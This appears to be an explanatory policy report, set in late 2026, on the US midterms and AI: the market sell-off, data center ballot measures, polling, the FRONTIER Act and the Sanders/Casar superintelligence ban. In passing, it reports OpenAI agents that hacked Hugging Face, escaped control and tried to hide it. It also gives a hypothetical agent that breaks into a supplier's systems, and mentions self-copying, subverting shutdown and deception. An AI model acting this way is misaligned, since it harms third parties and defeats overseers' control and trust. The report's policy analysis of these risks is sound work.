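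The selling spread on November 5. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closed down 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, which contains the biggest companies in that index, fell 6.4% and lost $2.5 trillion in value. Gioino put the loss at about $3 trillion, but that figure covered American shares in general and came from the middle of the trading day.

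The Straits Times reported these falls for November 5:

| Company or index | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | AI chips | 17% |
| Nebius | Rents out computing power for AI | 15% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chipmakers | 12% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power for AI | 10% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 7.4% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 3.6% |
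| Alphabet and Amazon | Internet services and cloud computing | 2.2% each |

Shares in chipmakers and companies that rent out computing power fell much further than shares in the large companies that buy from them. Four of the 11 sectors in the broader S&P 500 index rose that day, which indicates that many investors were selling technology stocks rather than leaving the stock market.

Analysts mostly blamed the sell-off on data center politics, much of it local. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading said the key theme was a slower buildout, especially because Democrats had won so many governorships. One was in Texas, and *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report carried by KSL, linked that result to fears for data center investment. Voters had also approved most of 41 ballot measures on slowing data center construction. Analysts at the bank UBS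 estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data center capacity expected in 2028.

They also named causes that had little to do with regulation:

- Interest rates had climbed late in the summer, which hurt companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that need to raise money to build.
- AI shares had risen so far that some analysts were not surprised to see them fall.
- Investors doubted that the enormous spending on AI would pay off.
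- Qualcomm, a chipmaker, had forecast weak earnings.
- Asian markets had sold off overnight, with South Korea's main index down more than 5%.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on November 5, at roughly $1.27 million a year to cover $10 million of debt. The price was a sign that lenders were worried about the company's survival as well as its growth.

Much of the decline came before the election. The Nasdaq Composite was already about 7% below its October 6 record on the evening of November 4, and it ended November 5 nearly 12% below that record. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since October 6, far more than they lost on November 5.

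Even so, some people blamed Ansari. Rossmann (2026), in *Arizona Rep. Ansari Accused Of Tanking Shaky Stock Market With Tweet*, wrote that her post had sent "shockwaves through the tech sector" and reportedly helped fuel a global sell-off.

There is no good evidence that Ansari's post caused the fall in share prices. The Reuters report does not mention her or superintelligence. The companies whose shares fell most depend on data center construction, which she had not asked to stop, although a pause in training would also reduce demand for their chips and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, which her proposals would affect most directly, were not yet publicly traded. Her post may have added a little to investors' worries about a Democratic Congress. But investors had much larger reasons to sell, and analysts still expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027, according to *How Democrats’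 midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

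## Did voters ask for limits on AI?

Voters asked more clearly for limits on data centers than for limits on AI. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, none of which concerned superintelligence. In polls that autumn, large majorities of Americans favored regulating AI companies, while support for halting development ranged from 30% to 68%, depending on the question.

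A voter can feel differently about using AI, regulating AI companies and building data centers, though people often treat these opinions as one. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a noisy data center nearby. Another voter might want strict safety rules for AI companies but welcome a data center for the property taxes.

### The data center measures

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, published the fullest count of the local measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). It reported that voters favored limits in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected a plan to require reviews of certain developments, including data centers.

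The other 40 results did not all create new restrictions. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in favor of them:

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
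| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Approved a nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Defeated a nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Refused to open particular sites to data centers | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada |
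| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |

Many of the binding measures apply only to large sites. Voters in the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Grove City's voters gave themselves a say over any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio and Ballotpedia lists three, probably because Ballotpedia counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

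Journalists have reported several other totals. An early Semafor article, quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026), said voters had backed limits in more than 30 localities across nine states. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) cited the same article for "over 30" measures. Casey Newton of Platformer wrote that voters had approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

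The figures differ mostly because the sources counted different things. Ballotpedia counted 40 contests, four of them in Wilmington, so its list covers at most 37 localities. Semafor's lower figure is consistent with that because it was only a minimum. Newton's 38 is slightly too high to be the number of localities on Ballotpedia's list, though he may have included other measures. It also can't be the number of restrictions approved on that list, because voters approved only 27, two of them nonbinding.

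Voters' reasons for opposing data centers were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cited energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, cited utility costs and pollution. These complaints would also apply to data centers that aren't used for AI.

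The measures also don't limit what anyone does with AI. A company barred from building a data center in Piqua, Ohio, can train the same model elsewhere, and Newton noted that AI companies could move to other states, other countries or even into space. Enough local bans could still slow the whole industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity, Hashim reported.

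The 41 contests were not a representative sample of the country. Data centers usually get onto a local ballot because residents are already fighting one, so 40 out of 41 probably exaggerates how unpopular they are elsewhere. But voters had also favored limits in all six of the local contests held earlier in 2026. In one of those, Monterey Park in California became the first American city to ban data centers by public vote, with 86% in favor, according to Governing. Better evidence of what a whole state thinks comes from an October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

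### Data centers in the campaigns

Ohio also had the best-known race in which data centers mattered. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Republican Senator Jon Husted after making them a central theme of his Senate campaign and calling Husted "the face of data centers". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers.

Michigan's Senate race was more relevant to Ansari's proposal. Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a pause in September, beat the Republican Mike Rogers. A candidate can therefore endorse a pause and win a competitive state, but the pause may not have won him any votes, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. They even won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

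Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a count Merchant quotes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money, just behind foreign policy. The party's campaign committee suggested messages about AI or data centers in almost half of the key House races, often attacking Republicans for supporting tax breaks for data center developers.

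Few of these ads seem to have been about losing control of AI. One exception ran in Montana, where the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned viewers that AI might cause human extinction. Some Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats for their own links to data centers. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.)

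### What the AI money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. They did not all want the same thing:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.
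- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

Leading the Future and Public First spent the most in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores brought little change in policy.

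Leading the Future did worse in November. Its largest spending in a competitive general election was for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan put the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put it at nearly $4.1 million. The rest of the network's general election money, about $10 million in all, went mostly to safe seats.

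Donors had apparently lost some enthusiasm by the election. Leading the Future began with about $100 million in August 2025 but reported no new donations in its last quarterly filing before the vote (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Money for AI safety had mixed results as well. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he later lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side lost.

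White found that AI and cryptocurrency committees were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races where they had spent money and the winner was known. But this is a poor measure of how voters feel about AI. By far the largest sum, more than $64 million against Brown in Ohio, came from the cryptocurrency industry. And in a year when Republicans were losing in Kansas and Texas, any group that spent heavily on Republicans was going to lose many races.

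### Was it an "AI election"?

Before anyone voted, AI safety groups said that the issue of AI was swaying voters. The industry's allies replied that people did not dislike AI enough to base their votes on it, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they had not caused.

Hashim and his colleagues reviewed the polls in late October and found that both sides were partly right. When the New York Times and Siena asked voters to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, less than 0.5% said AI or data centers, while 22% said the economy. AI tied for 19th place. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% chose AI as the most important problem facing the country.

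In the New York Times and Siena's poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime, guns and racism, though fewer than 1% of voters named it as their top issue. Hashim and colleagues argued that AI also fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. A question that allows only one answer will miss some of this, since a voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill may well name the cost of living as her top issue.

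Two days after the election, Newton gave AI more weight. He agreed that voters had punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, but he thought anger at the administration's closeness to large technology companies was another powerful cause. He wrote that Democrats now had a mandate to rein in data centers and the companies building the strongest models. A few weeks later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar argument in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), saying that voters had backed guardrails and that the party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

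After the results, Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes, except on ballot measures and in certain local races. The evidence favors him, because almost nobody named AI as their main reason for voting, and Democrats gained in places where it was hardly an issue. But "mandate" can also mean that most people would approve of a policy. Newton and Trahan have a stronger case in that sense, at least about regulation.

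Support for regulating AI does not necessarily mean support for Democrats. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Too fast, too slow or stop?

For the same poll, AP and NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In all, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a separate September poll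 in which only half of voters said AI was developing too fast. The second poll covered only voters, which may explain part of the difference.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, went beyond whether AI is moving too fast and asked a national sample of adults what they wanted done about it. It found 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% against. The result is strong because the question mentioned a drawback. However, it did not mention the risk of falling behind China, which opponents of regulation would say is the main drawback.

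In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents did not have to choose between the two goals, but Congress might have to.

Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do next. The most popular, chosen by 47% of Americans, was to slow down. Another 30% chose the option closest to Ansari's pause, which was to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

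Yet 68% of voters supported the Ban Act, which includes both a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Both results can be right, because someone who would rather slow development than stop it may still support a bill that stops it if the only other choice is to reject the bill. So 30% is probably a better estimate of how many people prefer a pause, and 68% of how many would accept one. Support for a bill can also shrink once opponents start advertising against it, and few voters could have heard much about this one, since its sponsors had announced it only a week earlier.

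There is less evidence on the ban alone. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on October 30 that more than half of voters in a poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Voters can oppose this without wanting a law against it, and the administration's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI may also have confused some of the people polled.

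Most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll were worried that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports another September poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. A ban on superintelligence is aimed mostly at the second danger. Someone more worried about criminals or governments misusing AI might reasonably want Congress to start with the models already available.

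## Which AI laws are Democrats planning?

Democrats plan to focus in 2027 on electricity bills, outside testing of the strongest AI models, companies' liability for harm, and hearings with AI executives. No party leader is known to have added a pause on advanced AI or a ban on superintelligence to these plans. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026. Trahan is now writing a stricter version.

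### The agenda after the election

Democrats were preparing many separate AI bills, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the likely majority leader, said on November 5 that one of his priorities would be to protect consumers from higher energy costs linked to data centers. This is probably the party's politically safest AI proposal, since voters had just rejected data centers almost everywhere they were on the ballot, and the House has already passed a bill on the subject.

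By early December Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio was planning a "mega" bill combining proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast reported. These proposals would regulate data centers rather than AI models, so a company could comply with them and still train a dangerous system.

Schumer may not get to set the agenda, because Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is running against him for majority leader. Van Hollen published a broader AI plan on November 23 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, liability for developers, stronger export controls and a bipartisan joint committee on AI. A few days earlier, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly.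 A new committee could combine work now split among several others, but it would need time to organize before it could produce a bill.

El-Sayed, who takes his Senate seat in January, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, told Reuters that Democrats would develop "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Both could vote for safety testing, but they might disagree about how much delay it should cause.

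### Testing and liability

Trahan plans to pursue two kinds of legislation, her deputy chief of staff told Reuters. One would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. For example, if a company built a model that was unusually good at biology, outside scientists could pose as amateurs trying to grow a dangerous virus and see whether the model helps them when they disguise the request. The company could then fix any problem before a criminal found it.

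The other kind would clarify that companies can be responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to cut costs, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers and cancels the shop's unpaid invoices. The shop owner didn't ask for a crime, and the AI company doesn't know about either business. A liability law could specify when the AI company has to pay for the supplier's losses.

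Testing is meant to prevent harm, while liability mostly compensates people afterwards. Having to pay damages could also make companies more careful, which is why Marcus wanted the law to hold them liable. That deterrent is weaker for the disasters that worry Ansari's allies most, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after an AI system had taken over.

### Hearings and requests to companies

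Hearings are the part of the Democrats' agenda that doesn't need the president's signature. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, notes that committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas and choose hearing topics. In August, Casar, Ansari and their colleagues had to ask a Republican Speaker for hearings. In the week of the election, Casar repeated that AI executives should testify under oath. No date for such a hearing is known, and Democrats cannot schedule one themselves until January.

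In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report any cases of AI tools doing things their designers did not intend. A company can decline a letter from the minority party much more easily than a subpoena from a committee chair. Pallone, the likely chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech".

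Congress can learn from questioning executives in public, but testimony alone would not oblige any AI company to change its models. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, so Pallone and Lofgren could both help shape any successor bill.

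The bill uses a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets it at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later improvements. Companies above the threshold have more duties if they earn and spend more:

| Developer | Money over the previous three years | Main duties |
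|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a government-licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

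Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

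A developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model or letting someone steal it, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI would probably have had to report this summer's attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents had escaped its control. But a reporting deadline would not have made the company notice the breach sooner.

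The largest developers would have to give their licensed evaluators access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The evaluators would report to the company and the government at least every six months. Their work would also cover models the company uses only internally, which matters because the models in the Hugging Face attack were still in testing.

Evaluators would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A fairly dangerous model could therefore pass if its expected benefits were large enough. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence would probably reject that standard, especially because AI companies expect enormous benefits from their strongest models.

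The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no requirement for companies to get government approval before training or releasing a model. It lists fines payable to the government, but no new way for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### Who would enforce it?

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, license the evaluators and receive incident reports. The US attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could do the same, so a Democratic state could act even if Trump's Justice Department did not.

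The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would have several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
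3. If the Secretary makes a written finding that the danger is imminent, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This power is the closest thing in the bill to Ansari's pause, but it would stop only one developer's models at a time, and only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce, who answers to Trump until January 2029, would decide when to use it. An administration that opposes a pause would be unlikely to use it often.

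Some specialists thought the bill improved considerably over the summer. In June the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called an earlier draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. In a release copied by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws.

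### Which state laws would it displace?

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters want one national standard to avoid what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls a patchwork of state regulations. Opponents worry that if the federal rules are weak, states won't be able to pass stronger ones.

Republicans have tried to override state AI laws without putting much in their place. In 2025 the House passed a 10-year ban on such laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. Trahan writes that the White House then tried to add the ban to a defense bill and, when that failed, told the Justice Department to target states with their own AI protections.

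The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits related to those risks, or report safety incidents. They could still protect children, enforce general consumer and civil rights laws, and regulate businesses that use AI. For example, California could punish a landlord who used AI to discriminate against tenants, but Illinois could not require AI companies to have more frequent safety audits than the federal law requires.

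In her December essay, Trahan praises the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as a blueprint and warns that the Republican effort would have erased them. But her office's summary names the same three laws as examples of what the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is meant to override. Unlike the Republican effort, her bill would replace them with federal duties, many of them similar.

The replacement would also leave a gap, because the clause covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above the compute threshold. A state apparently could not require a smaller developer to report a dangerous incident, and the federal government would not require it either.

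The sponsors narrowed the scope of preemption in the July bill, but the clause has no end date. The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Why the next version may be stronger

The current bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, which looks unlikely. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

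Trahan wrote on December 1 that strong safety and transparency requirements had once seemed the best she could hope for in a Republican Congress, but were now "table stakes". Her new version would respond to the danger of AI that improves itself and would make three main changes:

- Evaluators would get embedded access to the largest AI companies, rather than access on request. Amodei proposed something similar in September.
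- Developers would have to report near misses as well as actual incidents. If a model tried to copy itself to an outside computer and a security system stopped it, the government would still find out.
- The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, when a developer had not done enough to reduce catastrophic risk.

The third change is the most important for Ansari's proposal. The July bill requires imminent danger before the government can stop anything, but under Trahan's new version, poor safety precautions might be enough. The government could then intervene earlier, but companies would have more reason to fear a pause over a disagreement about how much safety is enough.

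Democrats will control the committees that handle the bill, so they will probably propose more, but it is less certain that a stronger law will pass. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI, and Obernolte is not known to have endorsed Trahan's changes. To win Republican support, Trahan may have to offer broader preemption or accept less oversight.

Even if a federal bill passed, states would still set much of AI policy. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

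### A voluntary alternative

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed a voluntary approach instead of new obligations. Under their Stop Rogue AI Act, a company could decline to take part without breaking the law.

Trump might be more willing to sign a bill for a voluntary program than one for a regulator, and the program could start sooner. But the companies most likely to volunteer are those already willing to cooperate, and the biggest ones have already made voluntary commitments at the White House. The bill would therefore have the least effect on the companies that most need oversight, and it would probably not satisfy Ansari.

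### Where Democrats disagree

Democrats were already divided in June between seeking compromises with Republicans and proposing sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A leading House Democrat had undercut Trahan and Obernolte's draft within days of its release. House Democrats had also set up a panel, including Ted Lieu of California, to consider what AI policies to take up if they won the majority.

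A pause divides Democrats more sharply. Sanders and Casar want to stop companies from building superintelligence, while Representative Scott Peters, a California moderate, told Politico that the discussion of AI so far was "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact", as quoted by Bracy. Peters does support some regulation, as one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Liccardo's view that slowing innovation would let China write the rules is a more direct argument against Ansari's call.

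Democrats divide differently over preempting state AI laws than over a pause, since a legislator could oppose a pause and still want to protect state laws. Those who want a deal may accept preemption to get any federal law through Congress. Those who think federal rules will be too weak want states to be free to go further. One safety group complained in June that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported.

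Democrats also disagree about whether to build more data centers. Schumer's priority is to stop data centers from raising other people's bills, which assumes that companies will keep building them. Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders want construction to stop until Congress has passed several other laws. Ansari was closer to Schumer in 2025.

### Ansari's demands and the leadership's list

Regulation is the only one of Ansari's demands that the party's leaders clearly share. Schumer wants to protect consumers from energy costs, Van Hollen wants mandatory evaluation and liability, and the likely committee chairs want closer scrutiny of the companies. Her demand was broad enough that several of these plans would meet it.

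Neither Schumer's stated priorities nor Van Hollen's plan includes a pause on advanced AI. Sanders, Casar and Warren support one, as will El-Sayed once he takes office. As three senators and a House caucus chair, they can press colleagues to take a position but cannot schedule a vote.

The ban has fewer prominent supporters. Sanders and Casar are its main supporters in Congress, through the Ban Act, and neither Warren nor El-Sayed is known to have endorsed a permanent ban. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so he has a better chance of finding votes than most members, though the caucus's members may not all agree with him.

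Ansari is most likely to get something like her pause through Trahan's new bill, even though Trahan has not called for a general halt. The bill could let the government stop a company that neglected safety, while Ansari's pause would also stop companies that took every precaution their evaluators recommended.

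## What would the proposed ban on superintelligence forbid?

The Ban Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also outlaw any AI system with any of six warning signs, such as the ability to automate AI research. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. The sponsors say today's models already have some of these abilities, so the law could apply to products people now use.

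Ansari has not said whether she supports the Ban Act, but it comes closest to being a draft law for all three of her demands.

### How the bill changed in September

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3 without releasing its text. A press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders called it "forthcoming legislation", and a one-page summary listed its main parts. They unveiled the full bill on September 23. It had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), but the Senate version later became S. 5493. Casar would need a separate House version, since a representative cannot sponsor a Senate bill. No House number or list of cosponsors has been found.

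The proposal became more specific in those three weeks:

| Part of the bill | September 3 announcement | September 23 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, first test | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Superintelligence, second test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
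| Other banned systems | Those with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands | Those with any of six "precursor" characteristics |
| Advanced AI | No definition | Trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |
| End of the pause | A regulator is running and has set clear rules and a review process | The new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Permission to build and release | Model reviews | A charter, a plan before development and approval before release |

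The two versions of the first test may differ less than they seem to. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that "beats" human performance, and *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, describes one that "exceeds" it. Both are paraphrases, and a reporter could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "beat". Neither story mentions systems that someone could easily modify, but that phrase may also remain in the bill.

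### Would a current model count as superintelligence?

Sanders and Casar described the ban in two ways on the same day. In their summary, they said it would cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the press release, they said it would cover systems that "surpass human intelligence". A model about as good as people at many tasks would fit only the first description.

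A prosecutor deciding whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was illegal under the proposed ban might start with Greg Brockman's remark, reported by Axios, that the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he is right, it does most intellectual work about as well as people do.

The September 3 summary would then probably cover the model, since a system only has to match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. A defense lawyer would reply that Brockman was promoting a new product, and would look for ordinary tasks the model fails at. Those failures would decide the case only if the law required a system to match people at everything or nearly everything.

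A rule about exceeding people in "most domains or tasks" is harder to apply. Somebody would have to list human cognitive tasks and count how many the model does better. There is no agreed list, and the count depends on how finely the work is divided. Law could be one task, or it could be split into drafting contracts, questioning witnesses and advising clients. GPT-6 Astra probably does not meet this definition, because Brockman's remark suggests a system that equals people, and the prosecutor would have to show that it does better than they do at most tasks.

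The ban's scope also depends on which people a model is compared with. A model could far outperform an average adult in law and chemistry and still fall short of the best specialist in each field. Sanders and Casar's summary refers only to "human" performance, so a court might have to choose the comparison group.

#### "Easily be modified"

The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level, which could matter more than the choice between "match" and "surpass". A developer can often get better results from a model by changing the software around it, without retraining it. If that counts as modifying the model, its score on a standard test is a poor guide to whether it is legal.

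A company can just as easily give a model more computing time, connect it to new tools, run hundreds of copies together, or remove the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. A developer might release a lawful model and later learn that a stranger had found a way to make it much stronger. The summary doesn't specify whether the developer would then be breaking the law, or how much work a modification can take before it no longer counts as easy.

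However, without the phrase, a company could build a superintelligent system, switch off one important ability and claim to have complied.

#### The power to disempower humanity

The second test can't be run safely, because evaluators can't let a model try to overthrow a government to see if it succeeds. They would have to infer whether it could from lesser abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about a model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at the other two.

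This test more closely addresses the sponsors' fear of losing control. A system could be worse than people at most things and still be dangerous because of one ability.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, took a somewhat different approach. It counts long-term autonomous operation, as well as superhuman performance, among the features of superintelligence, according to a summary by Congress Docket. Evaluators can partly measure autonomy, for example by giving a system longer and longer tasks to finish without help.

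### The precursor characteristics

The bill would ban many systems that fall short of superintelligence, so the definition of superintelligence may hardly matter for the strongest current models. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives the most detailed account of this rule. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them, and companies could not use such a system internally either.

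Reason and Roll Call between them identify five of the six:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers;
- providing "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which the sponsors gave on September 3 as an example of a banned ability, but this is a guess.

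Current models appear to have several of these characteristics. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and tried to hide it, which would seem to count as both hacking and deception. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said in their September press release that today's models can "hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". That statement could make it harder for a company to defend its model in court, although a press release is not part of the law.

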